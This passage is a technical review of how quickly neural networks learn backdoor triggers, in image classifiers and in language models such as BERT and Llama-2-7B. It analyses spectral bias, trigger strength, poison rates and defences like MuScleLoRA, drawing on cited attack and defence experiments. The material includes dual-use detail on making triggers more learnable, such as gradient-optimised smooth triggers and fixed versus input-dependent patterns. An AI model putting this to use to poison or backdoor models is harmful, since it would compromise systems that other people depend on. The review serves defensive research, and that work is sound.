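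Adam, a widely used optimizer, breaks the rotational symmetry because it scales the step for each weight separately. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that plain stochastic gradient descent is equivariant to rotations, while Adam is equivariant only to reorderings of the coordinates. Li and colleagues add that Adam is also equivariant to changes of sign. In experiments in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotating the basis changed the matrix that Adam fitted by about a third of its size, compared with less than one part in $10^{15}$ for gradient descent. Averaged over twelve problem instances, though, rotating the basis did not systematically change how well Adam recovered the solution.

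Rotating the data slightly can have a large effect on what a network learns in specially built cases. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, trained a two-layer network on points in a plane, where the best boundary between the two classes was bent. Adam learned a bent boundary and gradient descent learned a straight one. After they rotated the data by about 6 degrees, Adam also learned a straight boundary, which was worse than gradient descent's.

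However, Adam's dependence on coordinates does not make it favor low image frequencies. Flipping the sign of every pixel on the black squares turns the brightness shift into the checkerboard, and such sign flips do not change how fast Adam learns. Adam must therefore also learn these two triggers equally fast on the Gaussian noise images, if the flip leaves the ordinary task unchanged.

How a trigger spreads over the pixels may matter more than its image frequency. DePavia and colleagues analyse SignGD, a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount $\eta$. If the trigger alone determines those signs, one step changes a first-layer unit's response to the trigger by $\eta\alpha\sum_i|v_i|$. The sum is 32 for both the brightness shift and the checkerboard, between about 26 and 32 for any individual DCT pattern of that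 size, and 1 for a single pixel. In this simple case, each step would change the response more for spread-out triggers than for tiny patches of equal norm, but image frequency would make little difference.

### Triggers that vary with the input

A fixed pattern makes poisoned images more similar to one another. For two poisoned images $x_i+\alpha v$ and $x_j+\alpha v$, the shared trigger adds a term $\alpha^2$ to the inner product, so a correction to the network's output on one carries over to the other. If every image gets its own random pattern $v_i$, that term becomes $\alpha^2\,v_i\cdot v_j$. With 3,072 pixel values, it is typically about 55 times smaller and as likely to be negative as positive. Without a shared feature, the poisoned images are unrelated mislabeled examples, which networks tend to learn last.

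Most input-dependent triggers lie between these extremes. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) used a slight warp of the image as the trigger. The warp is the same for every image, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the image. Each new pixel is a weighted average of nearby old ones, so the warp changes an image $x$ by $(A-I)x$ for some fixed matrix $A$. The change is close to zero in flat regions and large at edges, and its sign depends on which side of the edge is brighter, so no single direction $v$ captures it. To recognise this particular warp, a network has to compare pixels with one another, and its output may have to rise and fall several times as the image changes.

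Whether a network needs such a function depends on what else is in the training data. A trigger might add $\alpha v$ to bright images and subtract it from dark ones. If $v\cdot x$ is near zero for clean images, the network can respond whenever $|v\cdot x|$ is large, which needs no higher frequency than before. It has to check the sign against the brightness only if the training set also contains correctly labeled images in which $\alpha v$ was added with the wrong sign for their brightness. The rule then resembles parity, where changing either of two features reverses the answer.

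Nguyen and Tran found a similar shortcut. With ordinary training, their networks reached high attack success rates by learning pixel-level artifacts of the warping process instead of the warp. To prevent this, they added training images with other, random warps and correct labels. The networks then learned the specific warp, and the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was still 99.55%. Nguyen and Tran trained until convergence, so this result does not show how much longer the harder function took to learn.

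Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) compared fixed and input-dependent triggers most directly, in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*. They took two input-dependent triggers, the WaNet warp and ISSBA, which uses a neural network to generate a different faint pattern for each image. They made six fixed versions of these triggers, each by taking the pixel changes from one poisoned image and adding them to all the others. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, all six had higher attack success rates than the originals at every poison rate. The gap exceeded 30 percentage points at low rates such as 1%.

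Zhu and colleagues also proved that, in a kernel model with additive triggers, expected confidence in the attacker's label is at least as high for fixed triggers as for input-dependent ones. Their experiments measured success only at the end of training, typically after 30 epochs, so the original triggers may have been learned slowly or may have had a lower maximum success rate.

As another measure of complexity, *BackdoorBench* tested how sharply the loss on poisoned images rises when the network's weights change. The loss was very flat for several fixed triggers and often very sharp for input-dependent ones, including WaNet. But it was also very sharp for the BadNets patch, a fixed trigger that networks learn within a couple of epochs. This sharpness is evidently a poor substitute for function frequency or training time.

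### Predictions

Spectral bias, applied in this way, makes three predictions about training time at a fixed poison rate:

1. **Strength matters.** For the same pattern, a stronger trigger should take fewer training steps, because its detector can change more slowly. This is the least distinctive prediction, since a stronger trigger also produces larger gradients and stands out more from the variation in clean images. In *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021), the loss on triggered images fell faster for larger or more visible triggers, but those curves track the weight given to the poisoned examples and not training steps.
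2. **Image frequency alone does not matter.** Two fixed triggers of equal norm should take equally long when the data, architecture and optimizer do not favour either. A difference on photographs would not refute this. A difference that persisted in a fully connected network trained by plain gradient descent on data with equal variance in every direction would contradict the symmetry argument.
3. **Input-dependent triggers are slower.** They should take more steps than fixed triggers of the same average strength, provided that the training data rule out simpler shortcuts such as the warping artifacts.

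## Fourier measurements of backdoors in language models

The most direct evidence that backdoors are low-frequency functions comes from experiments on text. In 2024, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on SST-2, a set of 6,920 training sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. As a trigger, they used either four rare letter strings ("cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq") inserted at random places in a review or the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". During training, they measured the frequency of the function the network had learned, on both clean and triggered reviews.

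### Splitting a text classifier into low and high frequencies

A language model replaces each token (a word or part of a word) with a vector called its embedding. The embeddings of a review, placed end to end, form one long vector $e$, and the rest of the network is a function from $e$ to a score for each class. Function frequency is how quickly those scores change as $e$ changes. Wu and colleagues treat the embeddings as fixed because fine-tuning usually changes them very little.

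To split the network's output $y_i$ on each example $i$ into low and high parts, they used the neighbour-averaging method that Xu and colleagues had applied to images:

$$y_i^{\text{low}}=\frac{\sum_j G_{ij}\,y_j}{\sum_j G_{ij}},\qquad G_{ij}=e^{-\lVert e_i-e_j\rVert^2/2\delta},\qquad y_i^{\text{high}}=y_i-y_i^{\text{low}}$$

They set $\delta=4$, which gives a text at distance 2 a weight of 0.61 and one at distance 6 a weight of 0.01. The split measures only how much the outputs of neighbouring texts differ. If a text has no close neighbours, the filter averages it almost entirely with itself, so it counts as low-frequency whatever its output is.

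Two ratios describe how the output divides between the parts:

$$\text{LFR}=\frac{\lVert y^{\text{low}}\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert},\qquad \text{HFR}=\frac{\lVert y^{\text{high}}\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

To track learning, Wu and colleagues split the correct labels $t$ in the same way and computed a relative error for each part, which for the low-frequency part is $\lVert y^{\text{low}}-t^{\text{low}}\rVert/\lVert t^{\text{low}}\rVert$.

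For both triggers, the backdoor's low-frequency ratio stayed near 1 throughout training. The clean task's high-frequency ratio rose gradually as the network learned to tell reviews apart, and the backdoor's was typically about two orders of magnitude lower. The backdoor's low-frequency error fluctuated at first and then dropped quickly, while the clean task's fell slowly. Wu and colleagues base their frequency explanation of backdoor learning on these results.

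### The constant-label objection

All poisoned examples carry the same label, and this alone determines most of the result. If $t_j=t$ for every poisoned example, any weighted average of the labels is also $t$, so the low-frequency part of the target is $t$ and the high-frequency part is zero. This holds for any trigger and any filter width, assuming the filter averages poisoned examples only with one another, as the separate analysis of the two sets implies. The high-frequency relative error then has a zero denominator, so only the low-frequency error is informative for the backdoor.

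The network's outputs are nearly constant for a similar reason. A classifier that hasn't started learning probably gives all reviews similar scores, and one with a working backdoor gives all triggered reviews a high score for the attacker's label. A low high-frequency ratio at the end of training is therefore mostly another measure of the attack's success.

Two thought experiments show that the measurement depends little on whether there is a backdoor. If we measure only the positive reviews in a clean data set, the labels are constant, so the target has no high-frequency part, even though recognising a positive review is exactly as hard as the clean task. If we instead pick 10% of the reviews at random and label them all "positive" without adding a trigger, the target on that subset is also constant. Yet networks tend to learn random wrong labels last, so a constant target is evidently not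 enough to make a rule easy to learn.

The measurement omits the rise in a detector's output between a clean text and its triggered version, and triggers differ in this rise. A filter applied only to the poisoned examples can't detect it because they all contain the trigger.

Wu and colleagues' result partly explains why networks learn backdoors before the clean task: once a network can detect the trigger, it has nothing further to distinguish among the triggered inputs. But the result cannot rank triggers. The target had zero high-frequency content in all the cases below, yet some triggers worked better than others. The paper's defence experiments add two triggers that use no fixed words. One paraphrases the text into a particular sentence structure, and the other into the style of the Bible. With ordinary fine-tuning of BERT on SST-2, the attack success rate was 95% for the rare words,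 100% for the fixed sentence, 94% for the sentence structure and 77% for the style. On AG News, a set of news reports in four topics, the rare words were the weakest trigger, at 51%, and the style reached 88%.

### Rescaling frequencies as an intervention

If networks learn backdoors first because backdoors are low-frequency, then lowering the effective frequency of the clean task should shrink the backdoor's lead. Wu and colleagues built a defence on this idea, MuScleLoRA, which combines three changes to training.

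The first is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights $W_0$ and trains only a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices $R$ and $L$. This limits how much the model can learn. The second is the frequency intervention. Stretching the input of a function lowers its frequency: $\sin(8x)$ is a fast wave in $x$, but in terms of $z=8x$ it is just $\sin(z)$. MuScleLoRA applies such stretches inside the correction at the model's penultimate layer:

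$$h=W_0x+R\,(Lx\odot S)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and $S$ is a list of scaling factors, from 1 to 28 for the smaller BERT model. The scaling is meant to lower the clean task's high frequencies enough for the network to learn them early.

The third change, gradient alignment, has nothing to do with frequency. It assumes that the defender has a few clean examples, 96 in the BERT experiments. At each step the method computes the gradient $g$ on the untrusted data and the gradient $g_c$ on clean examples, and replaces $g$ with

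$$\hat g=(1-\mu)\,\frac{|g\cdot g_c|}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c+\mu g$$

The first term always points along the clean gradient. For BERT, $\mu$ rises from 0 to 0.1 during training. For the two larger models in the paper, GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B, $\mu$ stays at 0, so the untrusted data affects the length of each step but not its direction. The low success rates on those two models (9% to 39%) are therefore weak evidence about frequency.

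An ablation, which removes parts of the method in turn, helps separate the effects of the three changes. The table gives percentages averaged over the four triggers for the smaller BERT model.

| Training method | SST-2: attack success | SST-2: clean accuracy | AG News: attack success | AG News: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.3 | 91.3 | 84.6 | 92.6 |
| Alignment only | 86.8 | 90.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
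| Low-rank only | 68.0 | 88.9 | 69.8 | 89.0 |
| Low-rank and rescaling | 52.4 | 87.4 | 68.0 | 89.5 |
| Low-rank and alignment | 32.4 | 82.1 | 4.4 | 85.0 |
| All three | 22.6 | 87.2 | 6.5 | 87.4 |

Adding rescaling to low-rank training cut the average success rate by about 16 points on SST-2, which supports the frequency account, but by only 2 points on AG News. Adding alignment instead cut it by 36 points on SST-2 and 65 on AG News. Adding rescaling to both lowered the success rate by a further 10 points on SST-2 but raised it by 2 on AG News. It improved clean accuracy more consistently, by 5 points on SST-2 and 2 on AG News.

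The SST-2 effect is also less stable on other models. Wu and colleagues repeated the ablation with a larger BERT and two sizes of RoBERTa, a similar model. Adding rescaling to low-rank training lowered the success rate in eight of the twelve combinations of model and trigger and raised it in the other four. With the smaller RoBERTa, it raised the sentence-structure trigger's success rate from 39% to 49%.

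Even where rescaling works, frequency may not be the reason. The scaling factors multiply the columns of $R$, and a different $R$ could absorb them, so they don't change which functions the corrected layer can represent, only how fast it learns them. Under plain gradient descent, a factor of $s$ multiplies the contribution of $R$'s updates by $s^2$, whether the function being learned has high or low frequency. An informative control would raise the learning rate of the unscaled version to match. Without it, we can't tell from the ablation whether the benefit comes from a change in frequency or a change in step size.

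Wu and colleagues also repeated the Fourier measurement with the defence in place. On Llama-2-7B, low-rank training with rescaling slowed the backdoor's convergence early in training, but the backdoor converged rapidly later. This fits the view that spectral bias affects the order in which a model learns more than what it eventually learns.

MuScleLoRA did much worse in later tests on text generation. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to answer questions and used three triggers made of inserted words or sentences. On FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, MuScleLoRA removed the backdoor almost completely, but clean accuracy fell from about 63% to 39%. On two data sets that supply a passage with each question, the attack still succeeded 72% to 86% of the time in five of six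 cases. They suggest that MuScleLoRA's constraints are too strict for question answering, which would explain the lost accuracy but not the surviving backdoors. They didn't repeat the ablation, so we don't know how much rescaling contributed to either problem.

### Do style triggers have a higher frequency?

On SST-2 with the smaller BERT, MuScleLoRA left the style trigger with a 33% success rate, compared with 13% for the rare words. Wu and colleagues suggest that a text style is harder to notice and so gives the backdoor a higher frequency, which would let rescaling help the network learn it along with the clean task. This explanation would rank triggers by frequency, but they proposed it after seeing the result and did not measure the frequency of a style backdoor. Their method could not have confirmed it, because the style trigger's target is as constant as any other trigger's.

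The rest of their results give the claim little support. They tested twelve combinations of model and data set. The style trigger was the hardest to suppress in four, the sentence structure in four, the fixed sentence in three and the rare words in one.

If a style backdoor has an unusually high frequency, adding rescaling to low-rank training in the ablation should reduce its success less than that of other triggers, or even increase it. This happened with the smaller BERT on SST-2, where the style trigger's success rate fell by 3 points and the others fell by 16 to 23. But the style trigger had the largest fall of the four on the larger BERT (12 points) and the smaller RoBERTa (27 points), and also on AG News.

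Some of a style trigger's apparent success may come from ordinary classification errors rather than a backdoor. Paraphrasing a review can blur or change its meaning, so a classifier may give it the attacker's label by mistake. In *SynGhost* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2024), a model with no backdoor gave the attacker's label on 42% of triggered SST-2 inputs and on 4% of inputs from a spam data set. *SynGhost* does not state which trigger this comparison used, so the 42% is not a baseline for biblical style, but it shows that a residual success rate of 33% on SST-2 could include many ordinary errors.

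To settle the question, researchers would need a measurement that includes the change from clean to triggered text. They could put each triggered text and its clean original, with their different labels, into the same filter. The high-frequency part of the target would then be nonzero, and its size would depend on how far the trigger moves a text and on which other texts lie nearby. Researchers would need to compute this for each trigger before training, then train without any defence at a fixed poison rate and count the steps to a given success rate. The success rate should exclude the rate at which a clean model makes the same errors. If style triggers have a higher frequency and take correspondingly more steps, the claim is right.

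Inserting a word shifts all later embeddings by one position, so a tiny edit produces a large measured distance. A fair comparison would ignore these shifts, for instance by measuring distance after aligning the two texts word by word.

### Related measurements in later papers

Cheng and colleagues also measured frequency content, using a backdoor that an attacker plants during pre-training. Its triggers are sentence structures, and it survives when someone else fine-tunes the model on clean data. They recorded the model's scores during fine-tuning and used a convolution to split them into low- and high-frequency parts. Clean examples again had about two orders of magnitude more high-frequency content than triggered ones.

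This extends the finding to another kind of trigger, but the objection about constant outputs applies even more strongly here. The pre-training loss explicitly pulls together the internal representations of texts with the same trigger, so the model's scores for them vary little. The fine-tuning data also contains no poisoned examples, so the measurement cannot show how quickly a network learns a backdoor from such examples.

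Two other papers cite Wu and colleagues for the low-frequency claim but measure something different. Wu, Cheng and colleagues compute the gradient that each training example produces on the model's output matrix. They apply a DCT to that gradient, keep the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the coefficients and cluster the examples. The poisoned examples form a separate cluster, and the resulting filter, GraCeFul, found at least 87% of them in every test on Llama-2-7B.

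Frequency here means how quickly the entries of a gradient matrix change from one row or column to the next. The rows follow vocabulary order and the columns follow hidden-unit order, both of which are arbitrary. Reordering the hidden units consistently throughout the model would change this spectrum without changing what the model computes. This kind of frequency is therefore distinct from both function frequency and image frequency.

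The clusters may also reflect the attacker's output more than the trigger. In these experiments, the backdoored model gives its normal answer and then adds a fixed sentence with a malicious link. Every poisoned example therefore pushes up the scores of the same words, which gives their gradients for the output matrix a shared component. This backdoor also complicates the constant-label account, because only the added sentence is constant and the rest of the response varies with the question. The model still learned it readily. After three epochs on FreebaseQA at a poison rate of 10%, all three triggers had success rates above 95%.

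*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same idea to federated training, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. In the main tests, with data spread evenly over 25 organisations, the method found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples. But it uses all the coefficients of an orthogonal DCT, which leaves the distances between examples unchanged, so clustering the untransformed gradients should work equally well. The detection rates are evidence that poisoned examples have similar gradients, but have no bearing on whether backdoors are low-frequency functions.

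In *ProtegoFed*, the closest test of the constant-label explanation is an experiment that paired one trigger with four different target outputs. Without any defence, the attack success rate was only 0.75%, compared with 78% or more for most single-output attacks on the same data set. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the higher frequency of a one-to-many mapping.

There are simpler explanations. If nothing in the input indicates which of the four outputs is correct, the model can match the right one at most about a quarter of the time, whatever the frequency. Each output also has only a quarter of the poisoned examples, which at the paper's usual poison rate of 10% is 2.5% per output, close to the 2% at which its single-output backdoors only begin to appear. A better test would let a visible property of the question, such as whether it starts with "who" or "where", determine the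 output. The correct output would then vary predictably, and researchers could change how often it differs between similar inputs while keeping the trigger and the poison rate the same.

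## Spectra and learning speed of patch, blended and smooth triggers

Image classifiers allow a more direct test than language models, because anyone can compute the spectrum of an image trigger before training starts. In 2021, Zeng and colleagues compared the spectra of eight triggers from earlier attack papers: two square patches, a small natural image, a watermark, a blended Hello Kitty, two nearly invisible perturbations and facial features drawn by a generative network. They added the triggers to clean images, applied the DCT and averaged the results over 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from PubFig, a set of photographs of public figures. They also examined German and Chinese traffic signs. (Not every trigger suited every data set. The generated faces, for example, needed the larger PubFig images.)

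Every trigger visibly increased the high-frequency energy in the spectrum of the clean images. The increase was consistent enough for a detector trained on DCT coefficients to find 98.5% of triggered images on average, although its training data contained none of these triggers.

### Why these triggers contain high frequencies

Patches contain high frequencies because they are small, and it takes many picture-wide cosines to produce a change in one corner while cancelling out everywhere else. In the extreme case of a single bright pixel, the energy averaged over all possible positions in a 32 by 32 image is spread evenly over the 1,024 coefficients, so three quarters of it lies at coefficients with at least one index in the upper half of the range. The share is smaller for larger patches, and is only about 12% for a solid 3 by 3 square in the corner.

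For the Hello Kitty trigger, Zeng and colleagues blame the mixing of two unrelated images, which could make neighbouring pixels differ more. This explanation is doubtful, because the DCT is linear. If the pattern and the photographs are unrelated, the average energy of the blend at each index is roughly

$$\alpha^2E_k+(1-\alpha)^2E_x$$

where $\alpha$ is the blend ratio, $E_k$ is the pattern's energy at that index and $E_x$ is the photographs' average energy there. Suppose the pattern had the same spectrum as a typical photograph. At $\alpha=0.2$, the blend would then keep 68% of the original energy at every index. The picture would lose contrast, but the balance between low and high frequencies would stay the same. Any relative excess at high frequencies therefore has to come from the pattern, probably from the cartoon's sharp outlines, or from rounding and clipping the pixel values afterwards.

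Other triggers have high-frequency content of their own. One of the invisible perturbations is essentially fine-grained noise, and the generated faces contain regular patterns left by upsampling, the step in which a generative network enlarges a small image.

Earlier papers had used all eight triggers in attacks, so high image frequencies evidently do not stop a network from learning a trigger, but the spectra do not show how quickly it learns one.

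### An optimized smooth trigger

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether triggers without high frequencies also work. They poisoned 10% of the training data for a small convolutional network that reached 85.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10. They made five simple smooth triggers by passing random patches and natural images through a low-pass filter. A second kind of smooth trigger came from an optimization procedure that used the same filter.

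Ideally, the procedure would search for the smooth pattern that a network learns best when the pattern is in its training data. That would mean training a new network for every candidate, so Zeng and colleagues used a shortcut based on a single classifier already trained on clean images. For an image $x$ and a target label $y_{\text{tar}}$, they computed

$$\delta=-\nabla_x L(x,y_{\text{tar}};\theta)$$

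where $L$ is the classifier's loss and $\theta$ its weights. The entries of $\delta$ give the change to each pixel that would raise the target label's score fastest. They smoothed $\delta$, added it to a running pattern, smoothed the pattern again and moved on to the next image. Changes that help with only one image tend to cancel out over many images, while changes that help with most of them accumulate. After each pass, they checked which wrong label the clean classifier now gave most often and made it the attacker's label.

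The two kinds of smooth trigger gave very different results on CIFAR-10:

| | Optimized smooth trigger | Filtered patches and images (average of five) |
|---|---|---|
| Early training | About 95% success within one epoch | Slower, with more epochs to converge |
| Final attack success rate | 97.25% | 75.54% |
| Final clean accuracy | 84.54% | 76.29% |

After that first epoch, the network's training accuracy was below 30%. If this figure includes the poisoned examples, the network classified at most about 23% of the clean ones correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It had learned the trigger almost completely before learning much about the photographs. On the German traffic signs, the optimized trigger's success rate was above 90% after one epoch and ended at 97.86%.

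Both kinds of trigger are smooth, so smoothness cannot explain the gap. A better explanation is that a trained classifier is already sensitive to the direction of the optimized trigger. A small change $r$ to an image raises the target label's score by about the inner product of $r$ with the score's gradient, so at a fixed strength the most effective pattern is the one aligned with the average gradient. A random smooth pattern is unlikely to align with it. If the filter keeps an 8 by 8 block of coefficients in each of the three colour channels, it leaves 192 independent smooth directions, and a random pattern would typically have about a fourteenth ($1/\sqrt{192}$) of the effect of the best one.

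This argument concerns the classifier that supplied the gradients. The poisoned network starts from random weights, but it has the same architecture and trains on mostly the same images, so it probably develops similar features. If the trigger activates features that the network is learning for the attacker's class anyway, the triggered images and the ordinary images of that class change the weights in similar ways, and training on either group speeds up learning on the other. In terms of the neural tangent kernel, $K$ is large between the two groups.

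A filtered random pattern has no such advantage, and it may also resemble the gradual shading in which photographs naturally differ most. That would explain the drop of about nine points in clean accuracy, because a network that treats a certain kind of shading as a sign of the attacker's class will mislabel clean photographs that have it.

Other differences could contribute to the gap. Zeng and colleagues do not report the strength of either kind of trigger, so the optimized trigger may simply be stronger. The procedure also chooses a label to suit the pattern. The optimized trigger is designed to fool a classifier that has no backdoor, so, as with the style triggers on text, some of its success might have occurred without poisoning.

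*TooBad* (2026) applies a similar idea to diffusion models. The attacker fine-tunes a model that is already trained, and first optimizes the trigger on that same model with its weights frozen, so the trigger can exploit sensitivities the model already has when fine-tuning begins. Fifty optimization steps took about five minutes, compared with roughly two hours for 50 epochs of fine-tuning. This is much less time than the trigger saved by needing dozens fewer epochs than the two comparison methods, but those methods differ in more than their triggers, so the choice of pattern may not account for the whole saving.

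### Learning order in the Anti-Backdoor Learning experiments

If networks learned triggers in order of image frequency, they would learn a sine wave with a few cycles across the image early and random pixel noise late. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* reports loss curves for both. Li and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 10%, without data augmentation. They also measured the attacks' final success at a poison rate of 1%. The table covers the six attacks that place their triggers directly in the pixels.

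| Attack | Trigger pattern | Changes labels? | Loss near zero after two epochs? | Success at 10% | Success at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small grid | Yes | Yes | 100% | 99.5% |
| Trojan | Watermark | Yes | Yes | 100% | 97.1% |
| Blend | Random pixels | Yes | Yes | 100% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic | Different for each image | Yes | Yes | 100% | 99.9% |
| CL | Small grid and adversarial noise | No | Yes | 99.8% | 54.4% |
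| SIG | Sine wave | No | No | 99.5% | 62.1% |

The random pixels have a flat spectrum on average, with three quarters of their energy at coefficients where at least one index is in the upper half. The network fitted them and the grid within two epochs, but took longer to fit the sine wave. A preference for smooth triggers would produce the opposite order.

It is also weak evidence for a preference for jagged triggers, because SIG differs from Blend in how it labels the poisoned images. Blend puts its trigger on images from other classes and changes their labels, so the network can fit them only by using the trigger or by memorising each image. SIG adds its wave to images that already belong to the attacker's class. A network can fit those by recognising what they show, such as an airplane, so we can't tell from the training loss on them whether it has learned the wave.

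CL also keeps the correct labels, and its loss fell quickly. It adds adversarial noise that disrupts an image's ordinary features, so the grid is easier to learn than those features. But at a poison rate of 1%, CL and SIG both had far lower success rates than the other four attacks. At that rate, whether an attack changes the labels therefore predicts its final success rate much better than image frequency does.

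When poisoned examples keep their correct labels, small changes in poison rate can have unusually large effects. *BackdoorBench* looked at the 500 training examples that Li and colleagues' method selects for their low loss early in training. With CL on CIFAR-10, none of the 500 carried the trigger at a poison rate of 5% and all of them did at 10%, although the trigger pattern and its spectrum were the same. Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so if these rates are shares of the whole training set, the trigger was on half of the target class at 5% and all of it at 10%.

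The result for Dynamic appears to conflict with the prediction that input-dependent triggers take longer to learn. A generator network draws a new trigger pattern for each image, but the loss fell as fast as for a fixed patch. Li and colleagues only used the finished generator to poison the data and did not follow the original attack's special training procedure. The prediction assumes that the training data rule out simpler shortcuts, but the generator's patterns might well all share some feature that serves as one.

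### Data augmentation and trigger strength

*BackdoorBench* (2024) repeated the comparison of loss curves for BadNets, a blended trigger and SIG, using a larger network on CIFAR-10 and varying the poison rate and trigger strength. In most cases the loss again fell faster on triggered examples than on clean ones, and it fell faster still when the rate or strength increased. The exception was BadNets, whose loss fell more slowly than the clean loss in some runs, although the final success rate was high.

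According to *BackdoorBench*, this is probably because the patch is too small to survive data augmentation, the random changes that training code makes to images. Cropping, for example, can shift a corner patch or cut it off, but a pattern that covers the whole image mostly remains. Li and colleagues had turned augmentation off because it hinders backdoors, which may be why networks learned the patch quickly in their experiments. Whether networks learn a patch or a blended pattern first thus seems to depend on a training setting unrelated to either pattern's spectrum.

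*BackdoorBench* also investigated why the blended trigger is learned early. At each epoch, it compared the gradients from different training examples and divided their squared mean by their variance. A high ratio means the examples push the weights in the same direction. The ratio was much higher for triggered examples than for clean ones at every poison rate and strength, especially early in training, and the triggered examples also had larger gradients. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the triggered examples were too few to dominate training. These measurements fit the earlier argument that a fixed trigger lets a correction on one poisoned image carry over to the others, although the shared label also helps align the gradients.

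Attacks are harder to compare when they differ in strength. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the Euclidean norm of the change each of ten attacks makes to an image. They also trained networks at a poison rate of 0.3%, where success rates differ more than at the usual 5% or 10%. Their results for a patch and a blended trigger are below.

| Data set | Patch: norm | Patch: success | Blend: norm | Blend: success |
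|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.84 | 100% | 4.92 | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.91 | 99.8% | 4.98 | 88.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4.99 | 94.0% | 9.95 | 84.2% |
| Imagenette | 6.94 | 86.7% | 13.8 | 73.5% |

The patch had the higher success rate on all four data sets, even though its norm was only 50% to 58% of the blended trigger's. In Seddik and Seddik's feature-learning model, a trigger's effect grows with the poison rate times the fourth power of the trigger's strength. On CIFAR-10, the blended trigger's extra strength should therefore have had the same effect as a ninefold increase in poison rate. Either the patch has some large advantage that the Euclidean norm doesn't measure, or their small model is unreliable for this comparison.

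One possible explanation is that the patch's change is more concentrated. The patch changes some pixel values by as much as 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the blended trigger changes none by more than about 0.19. On CIFAR-10, the blended trigger's change has a norm of only about 0.46 in an average 3 by 3 window, while the patch's change has a norm of 2.84 in one small area. The patch could therefore be easier to learn for a network that processes images through small windows, even if its sharp edges play no part.

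Strength still matters for other triggers. BppAttack slightly coarsens an image's colours, and its trigger has a norm of only 0.525 on CIFAR-10. It reached 99.8% success at a poison rate of 5% but 69.5% at 2%. Some attacks also use different strengths in training and testing. The Narcissus trigger has a norm of 3.43 in the CIFAR-10 training images and 9.98 at test time, so its success rate is partly due to the test trigger being stronger than the one the network learned from.

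If the sine wave covers all three colour channels of a CIFAR-10 image, its norm is about 3.1 at an amplitude of 20 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, close to the patch's norm, and about 6.1 at an amplitude of 40. Li and colleagues do not state the amplitude they used, so a weak wave could also have contributed to SIG's slow start. To isolate the effect of image frequency, an experiment would have to vary the frequency of one pattern while holding its norm, labels and coverage fixed.

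### Slopes of backdoor learning curves

*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) measures how readily a model learns a backdoor without using training time at all. It trains a model to minimise

$$L(D_{\text{clean}},w)+\beta\,L(D_{\text{poisoned}},w)+\lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

where $\Omega$ penalises large weights and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 1 gradually brings the poisoned examples into the training objective. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images against $\beta$, and its slope at $\beta=0$ shows how much the first bit of poisoned data achieves. The paper rescales the slope with an arctangent so that it lies between $-1$ and 1, where 1 means very fast learning.

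We cannot determine from these slopes whether networks learn smooth or jagged triggers more easily, because each dataset was tested with only one kind of pattern. The experiments used random square patches on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and a patterned mask over the whole image on Imagenette. The curves were steeper for larger or more visible triggers, which again supports strength as the main variable, since a larger patch has more total energy.

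For deep networks, the rescaled slope is also nearly saturated. When $\beta$ rose from 0 to 0.01, all eight combinations of network, poison rate and training length gave slopes between 0.9955 and 0.9992, while the success rate ranged from 42% to 95%. Undoing the arctangent gives a larger difference, since the loss on triggered images fell by about 1.4 at the lowest slope and about 8 at the highest. Even then, the slope doesn't fully predict the success rate, because two of the networks shared the highest value but had success rates of 81% and 95%.

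The experiments with simpler models are more informative about function frequency. Some used a support vector machine, a classifier that here compares images through the kernel

$$k(x,x')=e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}$$

A small $\gamma$ makes the kernel wide, so the classifier's output can change only slightly between nearby images unless its weights are large. On the digits, $\gamma$ ranged from 0.0005 to 0.05. A 3 by 3 patch changes an image by a norm of at most 3, so at the smallest $\gamma$ the kernel value between an image and its triggered copy is at least 0.995, and the model can barely distinguish the two. At the largest $\gamma$, the value can fall to 0.64.

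Lowering $\gamma$ made the backdoor learning curves flatter, as the bound on a detector's frequency suggests. The patch, and therefore its image frequency, stayed the same, but rapidly changing functions became harder for the model to fit. The curves come from models fully trained at each $\beta$, so they support a link between function frequency and trigger difficulty but don't show that training takes longer.

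### Later evidence on learning order

More recent work confirms that networks often learn backdoors early, but also shows clear exceptions. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a blended trigger on 10% of the images and sorted the training examples by loss. Most of the poisoned examples had a low loss, but some clean ones had an equally low loss. They compared the losses after training, so the result shows which examples the network fitted well but not how many epochs each one took.

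Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the order can reverse. In their experiments, a network fitted the poisoned examples first when the backdoor was strong, but fitted the clean examples first when the training set also contained cover examples, which are triggered images with their correct labels. They expect the same reversal for small triggers and low poison rates, but the loss distributions they present only compare training with and without cover examples. In *BackdoorBench*, a network trained with augmentation also sometimes learned the small BadNets trigger more slowly than the clean task.

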